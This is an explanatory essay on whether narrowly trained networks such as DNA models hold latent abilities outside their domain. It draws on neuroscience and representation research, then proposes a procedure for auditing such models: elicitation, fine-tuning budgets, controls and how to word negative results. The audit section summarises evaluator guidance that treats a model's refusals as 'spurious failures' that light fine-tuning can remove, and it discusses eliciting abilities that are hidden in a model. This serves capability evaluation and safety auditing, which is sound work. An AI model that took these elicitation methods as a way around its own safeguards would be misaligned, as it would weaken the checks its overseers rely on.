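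These networks remember things by settling into fixed points, which are states where the activity stops changing. Suppose a single unit has activity $h$, which changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=-h+\tanh(2h).$$

This rate is zero when $h$ is 0, 0.96 or −0.96. The balance at 0 is unstable: a brief upward push from the input sends $h$ to 0.96, and a downward one sends it to −0.96. $h$ stays there after the push ends, so the unit has stored the direction of the push.

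In tasks that required remembering one of two categories, the networks used a pair of stable states. To remember a direction, they used a ring of states, one for each direction, and several tasks used the same ring. Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable patterns dynamical motifs. When they silenced a cluster of units behind one motif, performance fell on the tasks that needed it and hardly changed on the others. Trained networks also resembled one another much more in how they grouped the tasks than untrained networks did, so the grouping came from learning.

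Economy does not seem to explain the sharing, however, because networks nearly ten times larger and without noise still shared their motifs. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the networks shared computations because the tasks had parts in common. If so, the result is less encouraging for premise 3, because narrow training data may include fewer problems with common parts. But even a single task can have stages that need the same computation. A network they trained on the memory task alone used one ring both to store the direction and to produce the response.

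### Separately trained networks that end up alike

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. If very different networks tend to form the same internal representations, a narrow network might form them too.

Much of the evidence comes from measuring neighbour overlap. Researchers give two models the same 1,000 items, find the ten items that each model represents most similarly to a given item, and count how many appear on both lists. If the models share four of the ten neighbours of a cat picture, the overlap is 0.4. Two models can have high overlap even if the distance between their representations of cats and ships differs.

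Researchers disagree about how much converges beyond these local neighbourhoods. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an "Aristotelian" alternative, in which only the neighbourhoods converge. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the apparent lack of wider convergence could come from how the first paper corrected its scores for chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that some large-scale structure converges across vision and language models, but much more weakly when the measure requires the actual distances to agree.

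A comparison with untrained models raises a further problem. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using centered kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. Some of the similarity between trained models must therefore come from their shared design, and training made them less similar on this measure.

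Even if convergence is real, one explanation for it counts against applying it to narrow networks. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes the multitask hypothesis that fewer representations can serve many tasks at once than can serve one. A network trained only on DNA would therefore have more ways to succeed, many of which may be useless for anything else. The paper also mentions a simplicity bias, a tendency of ordinary training to find simple solutions that generalise well, which could help a narrow network. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence so far fits the modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. This gives premise 3 some support, though most of the evidence comes from broadly trained models.

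### What a learner brings to the first lesson

A six-year-old starting school has already learned from a wide range of experience. *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2019) lists what evolution supplies at the outset, including a newborn's preference for faces and voices, a powerful ability to learn associations, and unusual self-control and working memory. The child then spends years looking at, handling and talking about things. If her visual circuits are useful for letters, that may be because she has used them on so many other things. We therefore can't infer that a network trained only on DNA would develop equally useful circuits.

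One answer is that data on a narrow subject can still pose many kinds of problems. A model predicting the next letter of DNA does better if it finds repeats, matches one strand to the other and keeps track of groups of three letters. Narrow data can also be plentiful. According to Saldaña Ulloa, children encounter between 10 million and 100 million words by adolescence, while talkie trained on thousands of times as much text. This is a good answer, but it is a reason to study the training data, rather than brains, to find out which operations training rewards.

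### Letters that people fitted to the eye

Premise 2 is that the older circuit was already close to what the new skill requires. For reading, this may be because people designed letters to fit the circuit. Changizi and colleagues argued in 2006 that writing systems use the same arrangements of lines found in natural scenes, such as those formed where one object partly hides another. Caltech's *Letters and Symbols Originated Across Cultures Mimic Natural Scenes, Study Says* reports that company logos, designed to be recognisable, closely match natural forms, while shorthand, designed for fast writing, doesn't.

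The abstract quoted in Discover's *The nature of writing* attributes this fit to cultural selection. Boyd (2010), in *Primed for Reading*, likewise describes scribes, priests and printers gradually working out writing systems over a few thousand years. But the fit may not have taken that long. People see horizontal and vertical lines more accurately than slanting ones, so Morin (2017), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Legibility in Writing Systems*, measured the directions of strokes in 116 scripts. On average, an estimated 61% of a script's strokes were within ten degrees of horizontal or vertical, compared with the 22% expected if strokes pointed in random directions.

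Morin compared 93 scripts with the ones they had descended from and found no tendency for this share to rise. Ten of 14 modern scripts with no single ancestor also had more horizontal and vertical strokes than chance would produce. People seem to invent legible letters straight away, presumably because they can see what they are drawing. Morin measured the direction and symmetry of strokes, so slow selection could still explain how lines meet, which is what Changizi and colleagues studied.

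On either account, reading is close to what the visual system already does partly because people shaped writing to suit it. Nobody shaped tax law or chess to suit a DNA model, but people can choose how to present a task to a network. Breslow and colleagues wrote binary puzzles in DNA letters for Evo2, and Roney and Ovchinnikov passed candidate structures to AlphaFold through its template input. The history of writing may therefore be a reasonable guide to what a determined user could get from a model, but a poor guide to what the model will do when a task is in its usual format.

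### Skills that nobody managed to learn

We can study only the invented skills that people managed to learn. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 conceivable skills need a computation close to one that an older circuit performs, and people can learn 40 of those 50 but just 10 of the other 950. We could then observe 50 learned skills, and 40 of them (80%) would fit an older circuit, compared with 5% of all conceivable skills. Someone who picks a task without regard to what a network has learned is choosing from all 1,000.

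This objection undermines the inference that because the skills we know had a suitable circuit, a new skill will probably have one too. It is consistent with Dehaene's claim that distance makes learning harder. In the example, people learn 80% of the close skills and about 1% of the distant ones, as he would expect.

Researchers can partly avoid the problem by teaching people something that no culture uses. Dehaene had suggested that writing systems avoid pictures of faces and houses because the visual word form area is poorly suited to them. Martin, Durisko and colleagues (2019), in *The VWFA Is the Home of Orthographic Learning*, taught 12 undergraduates an alphabet of 35 house pictures, each standing for an English sound. After nine training sessions over two weeks, the students read about 21 words a minute with few errors, roughly as well as children in their first year of school.

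So people can learn a wider range of scripts than history has produced. But these students could already read English, so they knew how an alphabet works and needed to learn only new symbols. They also read more slowly than people in an earlier study who had learned letter shapes borrowed from Korean. This may be because the new use was further from the older function, or simply because the 35 grey houses were hard to tell apart.

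Research on networks has a selection effect too, because an unexpected success makes a better paper than an expected failure. Researchers can easily reduce this effect by choosing a long list of tasks before they test a model and reporting all the results, much as Breslow and colleagues reported how Evo2 did across 100 rules.

### Months or years of instruction

Children usually take years to learn to read well, and that much training could build most of a circuit from scratch, so their success is weak evidence about what circuitry they had before they started.

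But the visual part of reading may need much less teaching than the rest. Simple decoders needed few examples to detect letters from the brain activity of untrained monkeys, and the students with the house alphabet needed only two weeks. Most of the years at school may go into connecting letters with sounds and practising until reading becomes fast. This is a fair defence of premise 2, but it doesn't support premise 4, that people can turn a network's computations to other domains with little effort, because learning to read as a whole still takes years.

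### Heyes's new mechanisms

Heyes offers a different account of where such skills come from, in which culture gives people new mental mechanisms as well as new material for the old ones. Heyes calls the new mechanisms cognitive gadgets. Literacy is one, and Heyes argues that imitation, understanding other minds and even language are others.

Imitation is an example of how a person could build a gadget. When a boy copies a man who puts his hands behind his back, the sight of the man's action is nothing like the feeling of his own, so he needs links between the sight of an action and the command to perform it. On Heyes's account, he gets these links by watching his own hands, looking in mirrors, moving in time with other people and having adults copy him. The links then connect his general ability to learn sequences of things he sees with his general ability to learn sequences of movements,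 which normally work separately.

Experiments suggest that people learn to match the actions they see with their own, rather than being born with a mechanism for it. Adults don't usually imitate robots, but after brief training in which they made the same movements as a robot, they imitated it as readily as they imitated people. People who have watched a sequence of key presses can reproduce it with their fingers in the same positions, but not with their hands crossed or with their thumbs. An inborn mechanism should not be so easy to retrain or so tied to particular fingers.

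If Heyes is right, premise 1 is true only in the weak sense that the parts of the new mechanism are old, and premise 2 is false because neither part did anything like imitation. By analogy, a narrow network might contain the parts needed for an ability but lack the ability itself until training connects them.

How much a network's existing circuits matter depends on how much training it takes to connect them, and Driscoll and colleagues have evidence that it can take very little. They trained networks on two tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and remembering a direction. They then froze the weights between units and trained the networks on a combined task, remembering a direction and then responding in the opposite one. This training changed only one new input weight for each of the 256 units, while more than 65,000 weights between units stayed frozen. The networks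 learned the combined task about as quickly as networks that had been trained on all 14 of the other tasks.

No part of these networks had performed the combined task before, yet they needed very little adaptation to perform it. Accepting Heyes's account therefore doesn't justify less thorough audits. The account suggests looking for abilities that a network could assemble from its existing parts, as well as those it already has.

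### How far brain studies should move a belief

All these objections leave room for the brain evidence to count for something, and we can work out roughly how much. Let $N$ be the claim that a particular narrow network has learned a computation that people can use outside its domain, and let $B$ be the claim that people learn cultural skills by reusing older circuits. Bayes' rule says that learning $B$ multiplies the odds of $N$ by a likelihood ratio:

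$$\frac{P(N\mid B)}{P(\text{not }N\mid B)}=\frac{P(N)}{P(\text{not }N)}\times\frac{P(B\mid N)}{P(B\mid \text{not }N)}.$$

The ratio is the probability of $B$ if $N$ is true divided by the probability of $B$ if $N$ is false. Suppose $N$ starts with a probability of 20%, which is odds of 0.25. Brains have been shaped by evolution and years of varied experience, and people have adapted writing systems to suit the eye, so we would expect brains to reuse circuits whatever happens in a DNA model. Suppose, then, that the probability of $B$ is 0.9 if $N$ is true and 0.8 if it is false. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, which raises the odds to 0.28 and the probability of $N$ from 20% to 22%.

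Suppose we test the network itself on a task outside its domain, alongside an untrained control. If $N$ is true, there is an 80% chance that the trained network will clearly beat the control. If $N$ is false, there is a 5% chance that it will do so by luck or because of a flaw in the test. A pass would therefore multiply the odds of $N$ by 16.

| What we learn | Likelihood ratio | Probability of $N$ (%) |
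|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 20 |
| People certainly reuse older circuits | 1.125 | 22 |
| The network fails the direct test | 0.21 | 5 |
| The network passes the direct test | 16 | 80 |
| It passes, and people certainly reuse older circuits | 18 | 82 |

All the inputs are invented, and someone who thinks brains and networks are more alike would choose different ones. If the probability of $B$ were only 0.3 when $N$ is false, the ratio would be 3 and brain studies would raise the probability of $N$ to 43%. That is a substantial change, but a single direct test would still be much stronger evidence.

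More brain studies, such as further scans of programming students, would leave $N$ at 22% if they bear on the network only as evidence about $B$. Together they could at most make us certain of $B$, and the table already assumes that certainty. The weak form of premise 1, that any new skill must use tissue that was already doing something, has a ratio of exactly 1, because it is true of every brain whatever networks do.

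Evidence from other artificial networks deserves more weight than evidence from brains, because those networks learn in a similar way to the network in question. Driscoll and colleagues reasoned in the opposite direction, using networks to suggest what to look for in brains. In The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, the neuroscientist Mac Shine warned that a mouse's solution will probably be far more complicated than a simple recurrent network's. The same caution applies to using findings about mouse brains to predict how networks work.

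### Closeness of computation or likeness of subject

Recycling theory may be more useful for predicting which tasks a network will learn easily than for predicting whether it has general abilities. If the theory applies to networks, the similarity of the computations two tasks need should affect transfer much more than how similar their subjects are. Transfer should be easy when the new task needs a computation close to one the network already performs, even if the subjects have nothing in common.

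This is one interpretation of the theory, which does not state it outright. Rathkopf takes Dehaene's earlier work to mean that the old and new functions must represent similar things, which is closer to similarity of subject matter. But in his statement for Edge, Dehaene described closely related functions as "isomorphic", meaning they have the same structure. Ciccione and Dehaene also rely on the computational interpretation, since scatterplots and forks have little in common as subjects.

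The house alphabet lets us compare these interpretations in people. Pictures of houses normally activate the parahippocampal place area, which is some distance from the visual word form area. If what a picture shows determined where learning happens, learning to read the alphabet should have changed the place area. Martin and colleagues found a significant effect of training only in the word area, where the response to house words rose relative to an alphabet the students hadn't learned. Students with a larger rise also read faster. But the study had only 12 students, and they may have been recalling the English spelling of each word after working it out, which would activate the word area anyway.

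Many results from networks seem to support the idea that training on one task helps with another when the two require similar computations, but researchers mostly offered this explanation after seeing the results. Training on brackets helped a small transformer recall the partner of a symbol. Training on copying strings, which seems at least as close to recall, helped little until researchers reset everything except the attention heads. Similarity of computation did not predict these results, since it could have explained either outcome afterwards.

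The head starts that Fittschen and colleagues measured are also hard to interpret. Early in the main training, natural languages helped most, then parts of speech, then brackets. Similarity of subject predicts the same order, but it would also put German, a much closer relative of English, clearly ahead of Turkish. Neither account readily explains the bracket network's later lead. The induction-circuit grafts can't separate the effects of computation and subject either, because the subject was English throughout.

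Evo2's results on shifted strings have the same weakness. The frameshift explanation came after the scores, and some of the scores don't fit it.

Driscoll and colleagues came closest to a proper test. They identified the motifs that the combined task needed, then varied what the networks had learned beforehand. Networks that had practised both remembering and responding in the opposite direction learned the combined task quickly. Those that had practised the former but not the latter learned slowly and unreliably, and those with no earlier training learned slowly or failed. The stimuli and responses had the same format in every task, so similar subject matter can't explain the difference.

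In a wider test, they trained networks on all but one of the 15 tasks, then trained only the new input weights for the missing task. They measured how close the tasks were by checking whether a network that had learned all 15 used the same units for them. Of the three tasks that had a stage unlike anything in the others, two were harder to learn this way than by training a whole network, while the third was easy either way. This gives Dehaene's corollary an independent measure of distance. But the measure requires a network that has already learned the new task, so it can't predict transfer to a task that no network has been trained on. And because every task had the same format, the experiment couldn't show whether a shared computation helps when the subject changes.

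### An experiment that could refute the prediction

Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by training networks from scratch on either DNA or melodies and controlling which computation each network is trained to perform. They would first remove long repeats from both kinds of data, then insert one of two artificial patterns. In the matching pattern, a sequence appears twice, and the network can predict the second copy by finding the first. In the counting pattern, a marker symbol shows which of two symbols has been more common so far. This gives four kinds of network, one for each combination of data type and pattern.

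All four would get new input and output layers, so that earlier training on the alphabet alone gave none of them an advantage. They would then learn two new tasks that use fragments of real DNA. The first, recalling which fragment came with another, requires matching. The second, identifying which of two letters is more common in a fragment, requires counting. The researchers would record how many examples each network needs to reach 90% accuracy, using several learning rates and many random starts. They would also include networks with random weights and networks with shuffled trained weights.

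If closeness of computation matters more, the networks that learned matching from melodies should need fewer examples to learn recall than those that learned counting from DNA. On the counting task, the networks that learned counting from melodies should do better than those that learned matching from DNA. If likeness of subject matters more, the DNA networks should do better in both comparisons. Using two tasks helps avoid mistaking a network that is simply easier to train for evidence of either account, since such a network would do well at both.

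The researchers would have to publish their judgement of which computations are close before training anything. Otherwise, someone defending the prediction could dismiss a bad result by deciding that recall wasn't a matching task. If the DNA networks did better in both comparisons by a clear margin, the prediction would be false for networks of this kind, whatever is true of brains. If the melody networks did better in both, an auditor would have good reason to choose tests based on which computations the training data reward, even when the tests and the data cover unrelated subjects.

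## How to audit a narrow model for capabilities outside its domain

Auditors can test a particular narrow model directly without waiting for that experiment. They can use much of the existing guidance on testing general language models, but they will have to add a way to choose tasks outside the model's subject and controls that show whether its training contributed anything.

### What current guidance and rules require

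METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published example guidelines for finding out what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work. The evaluators improve the model and its tools on one set of tasks, then score it on another. They also sort failures by how easy they would be to fix. A failure is spurious if a bug cuts off the instructions, or if the model refuses a task but a little fine-tuning would change that. The evaluators fix spurious failures or count those runs as successes. Wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea is probably a real failure and counts against the model. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

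The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that elicitation techniques can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends good experimental habits, such as running a pilot study and reporting negative results. Its techniques include prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line, and copies of a model that criticise one another, but none of these would work with Evo2, which can't follow instructions in words.

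The European Union has more formal requirements. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include fine-tuning, and which should match the skills of the people who might misuse the model. It also recommends large enough samples and controls for confounding variables, which would be just as useful for a narrow model. But the Code covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The chairs who led the drafting say on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these obligations.

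Narrow scientific models mostly fall outside the EU's category of general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Breslow and colleagues estimate that training the largest Evo2 model took $2.25\times10^{24}$ operations, over 20 times the threshold, but it generates only DNA. The guidelines don't mention DNA models, but under them a weather or chess model trained with $10^{24}$ operations is out of scope if it can perform only narrow tasks competently. Talkie generates text, but its training took only about $2\times10^{22}$ operations, on the usual estimate of six per weight for each token. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes systemic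 risk only above $10^{25}$ operations, though the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer.

The guidelines make an exception for a model that misses the normal criterion but "displays significant generality". This is little help with hidden abilities, because they only show up in testing. Someone would have to test a DNA model, for example, on tasks outside biology to learn that the exception applied, and the criterion gives its developer no reason to do so.

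Recent practice has also focused on general models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports with the Code's requirements, and all eight covered general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside teams using their own methods to test GPT-5 for abilities such as deception and planning laboratory work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning. The developer of a DNA or weather model could copy these arrangements, but would have to do so voluntarily.

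### Start with the training data

The first step is to list the computations that help a model predict its training data and roughly estimate how much each one lowers the average loss. If the four DNA letters are equally common, a model that has found no pattern has a loss of 2 bits per letter. Suppose 5% of letters belong to repeats of an earlier stretch, and a model that finds the earlier copy has a loss of only 0.2 bits on each of them. Finding repeats then lowers the loss by 1.8 bits on those letters, or 0.09 bits per letter over the whole data set. A computation that lowers the loss by 0.5 bits on 1% of letters lowers the average by only 0.005 bits per letter, so training reinforces it much less.

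The data show only what a model could usefully learn. To check whether it learned to find repeats, the auditor can replace the earlier copy of a repeated sequence with unrelated DNA and measure how much worse the model predicts the later copy.

Starting from the training data narrows the search. An audit of a general model might start from a list of dangerous tasks, but that list doesn't show which of them a DNA model could plausibly do. The auditor's list of computations will still have gaps, so it would be sensible to reserve perhaps a fifth of the tests for tasks chosen at random from a broad collection. If the random tasks reveal abilities as often as the chosen ones, the list of computations isn't helping the auditor choose tests.

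### Choose tasks that need the same computations

The auditor then looks for tasks in any subject that need the listed computations. Finding an earlier match could help complete a melody or a table of records. Predicting one strand of DNA from its partner requires swapping letters according to a fixed rule, which is also how a simple cipher works.

The evidence that capabilities transfer between tasks that need the same computation, rather than tasks on the same subject, comes mainly from small networks whose tasks all had the same format. The auditor should therefore also include some tasks from neighbouring subjects, and should write down which computation each task needs before running any tests.

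Auditors should spend most of their effort on tasks where success would matter. In the cases where unchanged models succeeded outside their domain, people supplied the specialised content and the model performed a general operation. So for each computation, the auditor can ask what someone who already had the necessary content could do with it. If a task is hazardous, the auditor can usually run the first tests on a harmless one with the same structure.

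### Try several encodings against simple baselines

The easiest test leaves the weights unchanged and puts worked examples in the prompt. A model that can copy a string may fail to do so in an unfamiliar encoding, so the auditor should try several encodings. For DNA models, Breslow and colleagues suggest representing each symbol with a group of three letters. The 64 possible groups would allow much richer tasks than four single letters do.

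However, an auditor who tries many encodings and reports the best score will exaggerate what the model can do. If a model is only guessing on 100 yes/no questions, its score with any one encoding will average 50%, but its best score across 20 encodings will average about 59%. METR's division into two sets of tasks solves this problem because the auditor chooses the encoding on the first set and reports the score on the second.

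The auditor should also report how two trivial methods score on the same questions: always giving the most common output in the prompt, and repeating the output of the most similar example. If the model does no better than these, its score is not evidence of an ability.

The auditor next trains linear probes, using control tasks and an untrained network for comparison. The next step is still worth doing if a probe fails, because the auditor may have chosen the wrong labels.

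### Fine-tune within a stated budget

Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities suggest that fine-tuning is generally a stronger test than prompting, though it can't guarantee finding every hidden ability.

The auditor has to set the adaptation budget before starting, and should follow the Code's principle of matching likely misusers. For a model that anyone can download, the budget might be 1,000 examples, trainable weights equal in number to 0.1% of the model's weights, and a day on one rented processor. For a model that only its developer's staff can fine-tune, the budget might be larger, but far fewer people could use it.

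Each network in the comparison needs its own learning rate search. Using a single rate for all of them once made frozen language models look as good as fully trained ones. The auditor should choose the rates using separate validation examples, so that the test questions remain unseen.

The comparison needs two networks that start from random weights, one with the same architecture as the audited model and a smaller one suited to the task. The smaller one is needed because a very large network that starts from random weights may learn badly from 1,000 examples, so it might be easy to beat. If the smaller network does as well as the audited model, a user gains little from the audited model.

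The auditor should train each network on several amounts of data and report the whole learning curve, so that a reader who thinks 1,000 examples is too generous can look at the score after 100. The auditor can also calculate the excess description length from the same training logs. Donoway and colleagues advise using the same example order for every network or averaging over several orders.

### How to word a negative result

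If the model misses the target score, the auditor should write "not reached within this budget" and state the budget, rather than write "the model cannot do this", because more examples or a better encoding might have worked.

A model that scores zero on a task may still have a useful ability. If it fails all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a user who made another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, which is enough when correct answers are easy to recognise.

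A negative result is more convincing if the auditor has shown that the procedure can find abilities a model does have. METR recommends applying the whole procedure to a reference model and checking that the score is reasonable. Qwen3 would be a good reference for a test of copying in an unusual encoding, since it can copy strings. If the auditor concluded from the test that Qwen3 couldn't, the test would need a better encoding before anyone relied on its results for a DNA model.

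### A worked case with a DNA model

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a DNA model can work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new string. This ability is harmless, and Evo2 has already shown it to some extent, so it is a good case for showing what different results would mean.

The list of rewarded computations includes finding repeats, swapping each letter for its partner, and reversing the sequence, because the two strands of DNA run in opposite directions. The auditor therefore predicts that the model will do well on rules that copy a string, flip every digit, or flip and reverse it. It should do worse on rules that move the digits into an arbitrary new order, or that replace each digit with 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and with 0 if it is even.

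The strings have 16 binary digits, so there are 65,536 possible strings, and 128 examples cover only 0.2% of them. All the rules give every input a different output, so both trivial methods score zero. With 200 trials per rule, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points, compared with about 18 for eight trials.

If the unchanged model falls short, the auditor fine-tunes it on prompts that illustrate some of the rules and tests it on others, since a model could memorise the rules it was trained on. The target is a score of 80% on the held-out rules after fine-tuning on at most 1,000 prompts. The table gives invented percentage scores for three possible outcomes. The control is the better-scoring of the two networks trained from scratch.

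| Outcome | Network | No training | 10 prompts | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early lead | DNA model | 30 | 55 | 84 | 91 |
| | Control | 0 | 0 | 6 | 35 |
| No lead | DNA model | 4 | 8 | 42 | 86 |
| | Control | 0 | 3 | 40 | 88 |
| Neither succeeds | DNA model | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| | Control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the DNA model takes an early lead, the ability is latent in it and can be elicited within 100 prompts. The auditor should then find out which rules the model learned and whether they help with anything consequential. The auditor can skip the compute-intensive control of training the same design on shuffled DNA, because a user of the model would have the ability wherever it came from.

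If the DNA model does no better than a new network fine-tuned on the same 1,000 prompts, its rise from 4% to 86% came almost entirely from the fine-tuning, not from the weights it learned from DNA. Anyone with those prompts could get the same result without the DNA model, so this test would give no reason to restrict it.

When neither succeeds, the auditor could write: "The model solved 9% of problems with unpractised rules after fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts, using the best of five learning rates. It did not reach 80% within this budget, and its score was still rising." The last clause matters because a model whose score is still rising might reach 80% with 10,000 prompts. That would be less likely if the score were flat, though some abilities improve slowly at first and then quickly.

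### The endless supply of other domains

The set of unintended domains has no end, so an auditor can never test them all. Yi Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, proves a version of this objection. Suppose each task accounts for a share $p_i$ of everything people ask of a model, with the most common tasks first. After $m$ tests, the worst-case error in reconstructing how the model behaves, averaged over what people ask, is

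$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i\right).$$

If four tasks make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of use, testing the first two leaves 30% of use untested and an error of half that, or 0.15. But if there are infinitely many tasks and none has a measurable share of use, the error stays at 0.5 however many tests we run, the same as if we ran none.

This result covers the worst case, in which behaviour on one task is no guide to behaviour on any other. Real networks are more predictable when several tasks share a computation, as in Driscoll and colleagues' experiments. An audit based on computations relies on this sharing, so it can provide evidence about untested tasks but can't guarantee how the network will behave on them.

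An auditor can also test a random sample of tasks to estimate how many a model could do, without identifying every one. If the auditor draws 100 tasks at random from a defined collection and the model reaches the target on none, it could probably reach the target on fewer than about 3% of the collection within the same budget. The estimate covers only that collection, so the auditor has to describe it.

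### Whether any large network would pass

The audit tests whether the model needs less data to learn a task than a network trained from scratch, and many models will fail that test on many tasks. Without a limit on training or a control, the audit would be open to the objection that every model will eventually pass, because a large network can learn almost anything with enough training.

The choice of budget is still partly a matter of judgement. A developer may prefer 100 examples and a regulator 10,000, and a model could pass at one budget and fail at the other. Publishing the learning curve gives both sides the same evidence, though they may still disagree about which budget to use.

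A user could also teach a model a dangerous capability that was never latent in it. If a new network would learn that capability equally well from the same examples, restricting access to the narrow model would hardly reduce the danger, but restricting access to the examples might reduce it more.

### False alarms and cost

Testing many tasks produces false alarms. Suppose an auditor tests a model on 100 tasks and it has a latent ability for four of them. If the test detects 80% of latent abilities and wrongly flags 5% of the other tasks, it will raise about eight alarms, of which nearly five are false. Repeating every positive test with new questions and new random starts would leave about 0.2 false alarms on average, but it would also reduce the correct detections from 3.2 to about 2.6.

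Repeating a test removes only mistakes due to luck. A model that saw the questions in training will pass every time. METR advises evaluators to look for specific evidence of memorisation, such as long quotations from existing solutions, because a surprisingly high score isn't enough to justify excluding a task. If the test uses artificial rules, the auditor can avoid most of this problem by generating new ones. False alarms do harm if they lead a developer to restrict a model that biologists need.

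The audit takes a modest amount of computing. Five learning rates, three random starts and three amounts of data make 45 fine-tuning runs of the DNA model. In the worked case, each prompt has about 4,200 letters, so one pass through the data in every run covers about 70 million letters in total. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo2 was trained on 2.4 trillion letters, about 34,000 times as many. Auditing 100 tasks would add about 0.3% to the original training, not counting the controls and the tests.

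Skilled people's time is likely to cost more. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, and an auditor of a narrow model also has to invent the tasks and encodings. To save effort, the auditor could run the prompt test on every task and fine-tune only on the most promising or worrying ones. They could also do the early work on a smaller version of the model, then repeat the important tests on the largest, because some abilities are easy to elicit only in large models.

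### The access each step needs

Some of these tests need nothing more than the model's outputs, while others need the weights.

| Step | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| List the computations that training rewards | A description of the training data, ideally with samples |
| Put examples in the prompt | The model's outputs, ideally with their probabilities |
| Train probes | The model's activations |
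| Fine-tune the model | Its weights, or a service that lets the auditor control the training |
| Train controls from scratch | The model's design and enough computing power |
| Train a control on shuffled data | The training data and a very large computing budget |

Evo2's developers have released its weights, so an outside auditor can do every step of the audit except, in most cases, the last. Public weights also strengthen the case for a large fine-tuning budget, because any user can fine-tune the model and the developers can't recall downloaded copies.

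The developer of a private model decides how much access an auditor gets. The Code lists activations, output probabilities and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust weights) among the things evaluators may need, but notes that such access can create security risks. A developer worried about theft could run the auditor's fine-tuning code on its own computers and return only the scores and training logs.

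An auditor who sees only outputs can still test prompts and encodings, but has to state the limits of those tests in the result, for example "not reached with up to 128 examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning". That finding wouldn't cover what people could do with the weights if somebody later stole or published them.
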